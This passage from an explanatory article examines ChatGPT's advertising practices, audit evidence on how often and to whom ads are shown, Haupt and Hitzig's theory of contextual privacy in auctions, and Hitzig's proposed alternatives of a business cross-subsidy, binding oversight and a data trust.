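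OpenAI replied that it shares no conversations or uploaded files with these partners and that users can opt out. It said state privacy laws require it to call the practice "targeted advertising." The practice reduces privacy for people who never look at their settings, but it is little evidence for or against Hitzig's prediction because it does not involve what they confided.

### The limits that have held

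OpenAI has kept several limits that would cost it revenue:

- **Labels:** Ads still carry a label and stay apart from the answers.
- **Sensitive chats:** OpenAI's policy still excludes conversations about personal health, mental distress, grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship.
- **Excluded users and ads:** Accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to minors get no ads. Political campaigns and dating apps still cannot advertise.
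- **Ways out:** Plus and Pro remain free of ads, as do Temporary Chats and the free plan with tighter limits.
- **Advertisers' reports:** Advertisers get totals and cannot see the prompts beside which their ads appeared.

OpenAI's refusal to show advertisers what users ask is the best evidence so far against Hitzig's prediction. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights* described ad buyers who complained in September that they could not see users' questions. On 26 November, Southern reported that OpenAI had no plans to give advertisers that information.

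But OpenAI also has a commercial reason to refuse to share conversations with advertisers. In the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, its ads chief said of the partners who sell its ads, "They're bringing the budgets and we control the decisioning." If only OpenAI can read the conversations, advertisers have to pay OpenAI to make use of them. Its refusal protects users from advertisers, but it is weaker evidence of how far OpenAI would limit its own use of them.

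Advertisers can probably still infer something about a user who clicks on an ad, because they can describe the conversations in which they want it to appear and add a tracking code to its link. For example, a furniture shop could write an ad for people who are moving out after a separation. The shop would never see a chat, but it could guess why someone arrived through that link. OpenAI limits this risk by treating the descriptions as hints and by keeping ads out of conversations about relationship distress.

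The separation between ads and answers may become harder to maintain. In the same interview, OpenAI's ads chief expected formats to become "more native," advertisers' term for ads that blend in with their surroundings. Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September, are a step in that direction. Advertisers can read whatever users write to them through an ad, so people could end up confiding directly in a seller.

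### Who sees the ads, and how often

Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published an audit in August that is the main independent evidence on who gets ads. They based simulated accounts on the income and racial makeup of real neighborhoods, then ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. According to Communicate Online, the odds of an ad fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income. If that pattern holds across the whole range, a $50,000 difference in income would cut the odds by roughly 60%.

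The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not explain the effect of income, which might come from advertisers' choices or from differences between the simulated conversations. The ads in the audit were clearly separate from the answers, which supports OpenAI on that point.

Estimates of how often ads appear vary with the prompts. The audit found 3,602 ads, fewer than 3 per 100 conversations. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses for the marketing company Evertune. SE Ranking, which sells a tool for tracking ChatGPT ads, found them on 26% of 50,006 prompts in July, but its prompts were all commercial, so its figure is too high for ordinary use. The trend is clearer. Ads per user per hour in the United States rose 105% between April and late July,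 according to an analyst quoted in Marketing Brew's *OpenAI lays out ad-credit policies*.

The ad business has grown even faster. Its annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from 21 October, reported a total of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of countries at 83 and the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

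Even so, $1 billion a year is less than a dollar per weekly user, and small compared with the projected $14 billion loss. The Keyword, citing Adweek, reported that OpenAI is aiming for $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, though OpenAI had not confirmed the figure. With today's audience, that would be about $83 per user per year. OpenAI could get closer by attracting more users or showing them more ads. It could also make each ad more effective, and its most valuable resource for doing so is what people tell ChatGPT.

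## Her privacy economics and the alternatives she proposed

In her academic work, Hitzig has studied how much the organizer of a procedure, such as an auction, should learn about its participants.

### Learning no more than the outcome requires

*Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2024) examines auctions, votes, school admissions and other procedures in which someone collects private information to reach a decision. Hitzig wrote it with Andreas Haupt, then a researcher at MIT. They posted a first version in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the idea predates the dispute over ads.

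Under their standard, contextual privacy, the organizer of a procedure should learn no more about a person than the outcome requires. Let θ be a person's private information, θ′ another value it might have had, and φ the rule that turns everyone's information into an outcome. The procedure violates that person's privacy if the organizer can tell θ from θ′ even though φ gives the same outcome for both, with everyone else's information held fixed.

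In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If Ana would pay up to $10 for a painting, Ben $7 and Carla $3, Ana wins and pays $7. The seller needs Ben's exact figure, because it sets the price, but otherwise needs to know only that Ana would pay at least $7 and Carla no more than $7.

| Procedure | Seller learns about Ana | About Ben | About Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
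| Sealed bids | Exactly $10 | Exactly $7 | Exactly $3 |
| Rising price, all three from the start | At least $7 | Exactly $7 | Exactly $3 |
| Rising price, Carla joins late | At least $7 | Exactly $7 | At most $7 |
| Falling price, until two people accept | Exactly $10 | Exactly $7 | At most $7 |

Sealed bids show the seller how much each bidder would pay. An auction with a rising price reveals less. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are bidding, and Ben would pay up to $7, Carla up to $3, and Ana more than either. The auction stops when Ben drops out, so the seller never learns how much more Ana would have paid, but does learn Carla's limit when she drops out at $3. To fix this, Haupt and Hitzig proposed starting with only two bidders and letting another join at the current price whenever someone leaves. If Ana and Ben go first, the seller asks Carla only whether she would pay more than $7.

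Carla kept her $3 private only because she was last in line, and the seller has to choose the order before knowing who will lose. Sometimes no order avoids the problem. Suppose Carla, like Ben, would pay $7. If only one of them had bid $3 instead, the price would still have been $7, but if both had, it would have dropped to $3. A seller who questions one person at a time must therefore get an answer from someone whose answer doesn't affect the outcome on its own.

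Haupt and Hitzig concluded that in such cases "the designer must choose whose privacy to protect." Their rising-price design protects the winner and the losers questioned late. In a *Supplemental Appendix*, they describe a falling-price version that protects all the losers, along with winners questioned late. The same problem arises when three people vote on a yes-or-no question and all favor yes. The first two to answer reveal their votes, and only the third can keep hers secret.

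What the seller learns matters because the seller may use it later. A seller who knows that Ana would have paid $10 can charge her more next time. Haupt and Hitzig cite a lawsuit in which Texas alleged that Google did this to advertisers by using their past bids to set individual minimum prices.

Other economists have since found drawbacks to this kind of privacy. In *Private From Whom?* (2025), Gao and Tang showed that hiding more from the other bidders means revealing more to the auctioneer in the procedures they studied. The distinction between privacy from other participants and privacy from the operator also applies to OpenAI's promise of privacy from advertisers.

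Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, identified a conflict between bidders' privacy and the seller's honesty. In a falling-price auction with bids of 100, 10 and 1, the seller learns the winner's bid of 100 before finding the price of 10. If bidders see only their own messages, the seller can charge the winner 100 by pretending that a rival bid the same. Nakamura and Okamoto proved that, with at least three bidders and three possible values, no fixed procedure of private questions can both hide how far losing bids fall below the price and prevent the seller from profiting by undetected cheating. Publicly announcing the price and the bidder who set it can solve the problem, but it exposes that bidder.

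### From auctions to a recipe chat

The paper's examples come from auctions, votes and assignments. Haupt and Hitzig did not apply its test to chatbot ads, but doing so helps separate two questions about ChatGPT.

Suppose a user asks for a lasagna recipe and mentions that she wants to impress her new boss. To choose between an ad for a meal kit and one for running shoes, an ad system needs only the topic of the conversation, which is cooking. The boss is irrelevant, since the user would have seen the same ad if she had been cooking for neighbors. A system would pass the test if it received only the word "cooking", but not if it received the whole conversation.

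OpenAI's safeguards complicate this, because some part of the system has to detect that a conversation is about grief to keep ads out of it. Contextual privacy would still limit what that part passes on. It could send the ad system a "no ad" signal without the reason.

The test is less useful against ad personalization. Suppose the user mentioned a pay cut last month, and the system now picks an ad for a cheaper meal kit as a result. Learning about the pay cut no longer counts as a violation, because it affected the outcome. Contextual privacy does not restrict the rule for choosing ads, so a company can satisfy it with a rule that uses everything it knows, which is the kind Hitzig fears most.

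The theory also concerns what an organizer learns. An auctioneer can avoid asking Carla about her $3, but ChatGPT must process a message to answer it, and OpenAI usually stores the chat afterward. The dispute is about whether OpenAI may use those conversations again to sell something.

Haupt and Hitzig linked their work to purpose limitation, a principle in European law that is closer to that dispute. Under it, an organization that collects personal data for one purpose may not process it further in a way incompatible with that purpose. Someone still has to decide whether advertising is compatible with answering a question, and enforce the decision. Hitzig's research explains why it is dangerous for an organization to learn more than it needs, but her proposals about money and control matter more for data a company already holds.

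### Who pays and who decides

Hitzig had worked on money and control before. She wrote *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019) with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the economist Glen Weyl. The paper proposes a common fund that tops up private donations to favor projects with many supporters. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a project with nine $1 donations receives $81, while a project with a single $9 donation receives $9. A later paper, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, connects concentrated economic power to concentrated political power, according to the summary on her Johns Hopkins profile.

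She was also discussing how to govern AI companies while she still worked at one. The Intelligence Horizon's interview *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here's What She Told Us Weeks Before*, which predates the essay, covers where companies' incentives diverge from users' interests.

In the essay, she rejected what she called the "false choice" between running ads and shutting out people who cannot pay, SiliconANGLE reported. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026), an Ars Technica article, lists her three alternatives and the precedents she gave for them. A cross-subsidy from business customers could replace ads. The other two, binding oversight and a data trust or cooperative, would govern how ads use conversational data, so a company could adopt either and keep advertising.

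### A cross-subsidy from businesses

Hitzig proposed that businesses buying high-value AI work should help pay for everyone else's free access. She modeled this on the US Universal Service Fund, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees. Telecommunications companies pay the fund a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international services, and most add the charge to their customers' bills. The FCC resets the percentage every quarter, roughly by dividing the fund's projected costs by the companies' projected revenue. The money supports networks in rural areas, discounts for low-income households, and connections for schools, libraries and rural clinics.

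A levy on AI could work the same way. The following figures are hypothetical:

- Businesses spend $100 billion a year on AI services.
- AI companies serve 1 billion free users at a cost of $10 each, or $10 billion in total.
- A 10% levy on the business spending covers that cost. A law firm that spends $1 million on AI pays another $100,000.
- Each AI company receives $10 a year for every free user it serves.

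Replacing only the revenue from ChatGPT's current ads would take much less. Those ads bring in about $1 billion a year, or 1% of the business spending in the example. But OpenAI's reported target of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030 would equal all of that spending. Business spending on AI will probably grow too, but a subsidy is easier to introduce before a company depends on ads.

An AI levy's rate could climb as spending moves out of its reach, as happened with the Universal Service Fund. The fund's rate rose from under 6% in 2000 to over 35% in 2025, largely because customers moved from telephone services to internet services that mostly do not contribute. Businesses could avoid an AI levy by downloading open-weight models and running them on their own computers. If a fifth of the spending in the example disappeared this way, the rate would have to rise from 10% to 12.5% to raise the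 same amount, giving the remaining businesses more reason to leave. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by also charging for rented computing power, but companies with their own chips would still escape.

*Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that someone has to fund AI services and that discouraging ads would lead to higher paywalls, though it accepts that paid plans can also support cross-subsidies. Under Hitzig's proposal, businesses would pay first and then pass some of the cost on to their customers, much as advertisers do now, but the money would not depend on what anyone had confided.

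A subsidy would serve Hitzig's purpose only if it came with a condition, such as no ads on the free plans it supports. Otherwise, a company could take the subsidy and still sell ads.

AI companies already voluntarily use revenue from paying customers to support free users. Anthropic told reporters that more than 80% of its revenue came from enterprise customers, according to Edwards, and it offers a free version of Claude without ads. OpenAI's paying customers also help support its free users. The main argument for an industry-wide levy is that a company that subsidizes free users alone risks losing business customers to a rival with fewer free users to support. No legislature appears to have enacted such a levy.

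### Oversight that a company must obey

If a cross-subsidy is not possible, Hitzig wants real oversight, "not a blog post of principles," as SiliconANGLE quoted her. An independent body would have binding authority over how a company uses conversational data to target ads. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have had to submit its April change on ads near medical, legal and financial advice to that body first, and drop the change if the body rejected it.

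Hitzig named German co-determination as a partial precedent. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the top managers. Shareholders can still prevail, because they can effectively choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. The law also gives customers no representation. The rules for individual workplaces come closer to what Hitzig wants. An employer needs the consent of the works council, a body elected by the staff, before introducing technology that can monitor employees. If the two cannot agree, a conciliation board makes a binding decision.

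Gizmodo liked the idea of binding oversight but objected that Meta had created an Oversight Board and then "routinely ignored and flouted it." That criticism is too broad. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether individual posts stay up, unless doing so would break the law, but the board's recommendations on general policy are only advice. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking program and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized the company for acting hastily and outside its regular procedure.

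Meta's board is therefore weak evidence against a body with real power over policy. It does strongly suggest that a company that writes an oversight body's mandate will keep the decisions it cares about most for itself. For OpenAI, those decisions would include which conversations may carry ads and what data may be used to select the ads.

Formal power may not be enough either. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the directors. An oversight body that a company sets up voluntarily could face similar pressure when a lot of advertising revenue is at stake.

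The best reply is to give the oversight body its power by law. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to accept an independent privacy committee on its board and regular checks by an outside assessor. The agency could impose those terms only after years of alleged violations, while Hitzig wants oversight in place beforehand.

The body would also need access to OpenAI's records. Like the bidders in Nakamura and Okamoto's auction, ChatGPT's users cannot tell whether the system followed its rules, because each sees only their own conversation and ad. The body could compare many cases, but some of its staff might then have to read private conversations. It could limit this intrusion by testing the system with invented users, as independent auditors have already done from outside.

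OpenAI has not announced any outside body with binding power over its ads.

### A trust or cooperative for users' data

Hitzig's third proposal would transfer control over how users' data is used from the company to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests. In a trust, trustees would make the decisions, and users could sue them for breaking that duty. In a cooperative, users would be members and elect the people in charge.

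She cites as a precedent MIDATA, a Swiss nonprofit cooperative for health data founded in 2015. People store copies of their medical and other health data in personal accounts and decide for each study whether researchers may use them. An ethics board reviews the proposed studies. Account holders can also join the cooperative, which gives each member one vote on how to run it.

This arrangement suits research because a study has a stated question, a known research team and a limited set of data. Someone with hay fever can take a few minutes to decide whether to share a symptom diary. But ChatGPT may choose an ad from thousands of advertisers in the middle of a conversation, many times a day, so nobody could consider each request separately. If the cooperative asked for general permission once, the result would be much like OpenAI's existing settings, which many people never open.

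Voting has a similar weakness, as the low turnout in Facebook's policy votes showed. Most ChatGPT users probably wouldn't vote in a cooperative's elections either.

A trust could still protect people who never vote or change a setting. Its trustees could adopt standing rules, such as allowing ads based on the current recipe but none based on past conversations. They would have to defend those rules as good for users, while OpenAI's managers also have to consider revenue. The trust would need income that did not grow with the number of ads, or it would have the same incentives as OpenAI.

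A trust could also bring ad selection closer to contextual privacy. Haupt and Hitzig noted that a trusted third party can eliminate every violation by collecting the information itself and reporting only the outcome. For ChatGPT, the trust could run the matching system and return only the chosen ad. OpenAI would still process the conversation to respond, but its advertising business would learn nothing from it beyond which ad was chosen.

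Getting people to trust the third party is difficult. Haupt and Hitzig mostly studied procedures that do not need one, partly because people may not believe protections they cannot understand. In a survey they cited, only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's claim that their messages were end-to-end encrypted. A data trust would also put many intimate conversations within reach of a new organization, which could suffer a breach or come under political pressure.

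The European Union has partly put this idea into law. Its Data Governance Act, adopted in 2022, set rules for data cooperatives and other intermediaries, including a duty to act in the best interests of the individuals they serve. But the act did not require AI companies to hand control of their users' conversations to such a body, and no major chatbot company appears to have done so voluntarily. ChatGPT users can export their chats and could give them to a cooperative, but OpenAI would still have its own copy.
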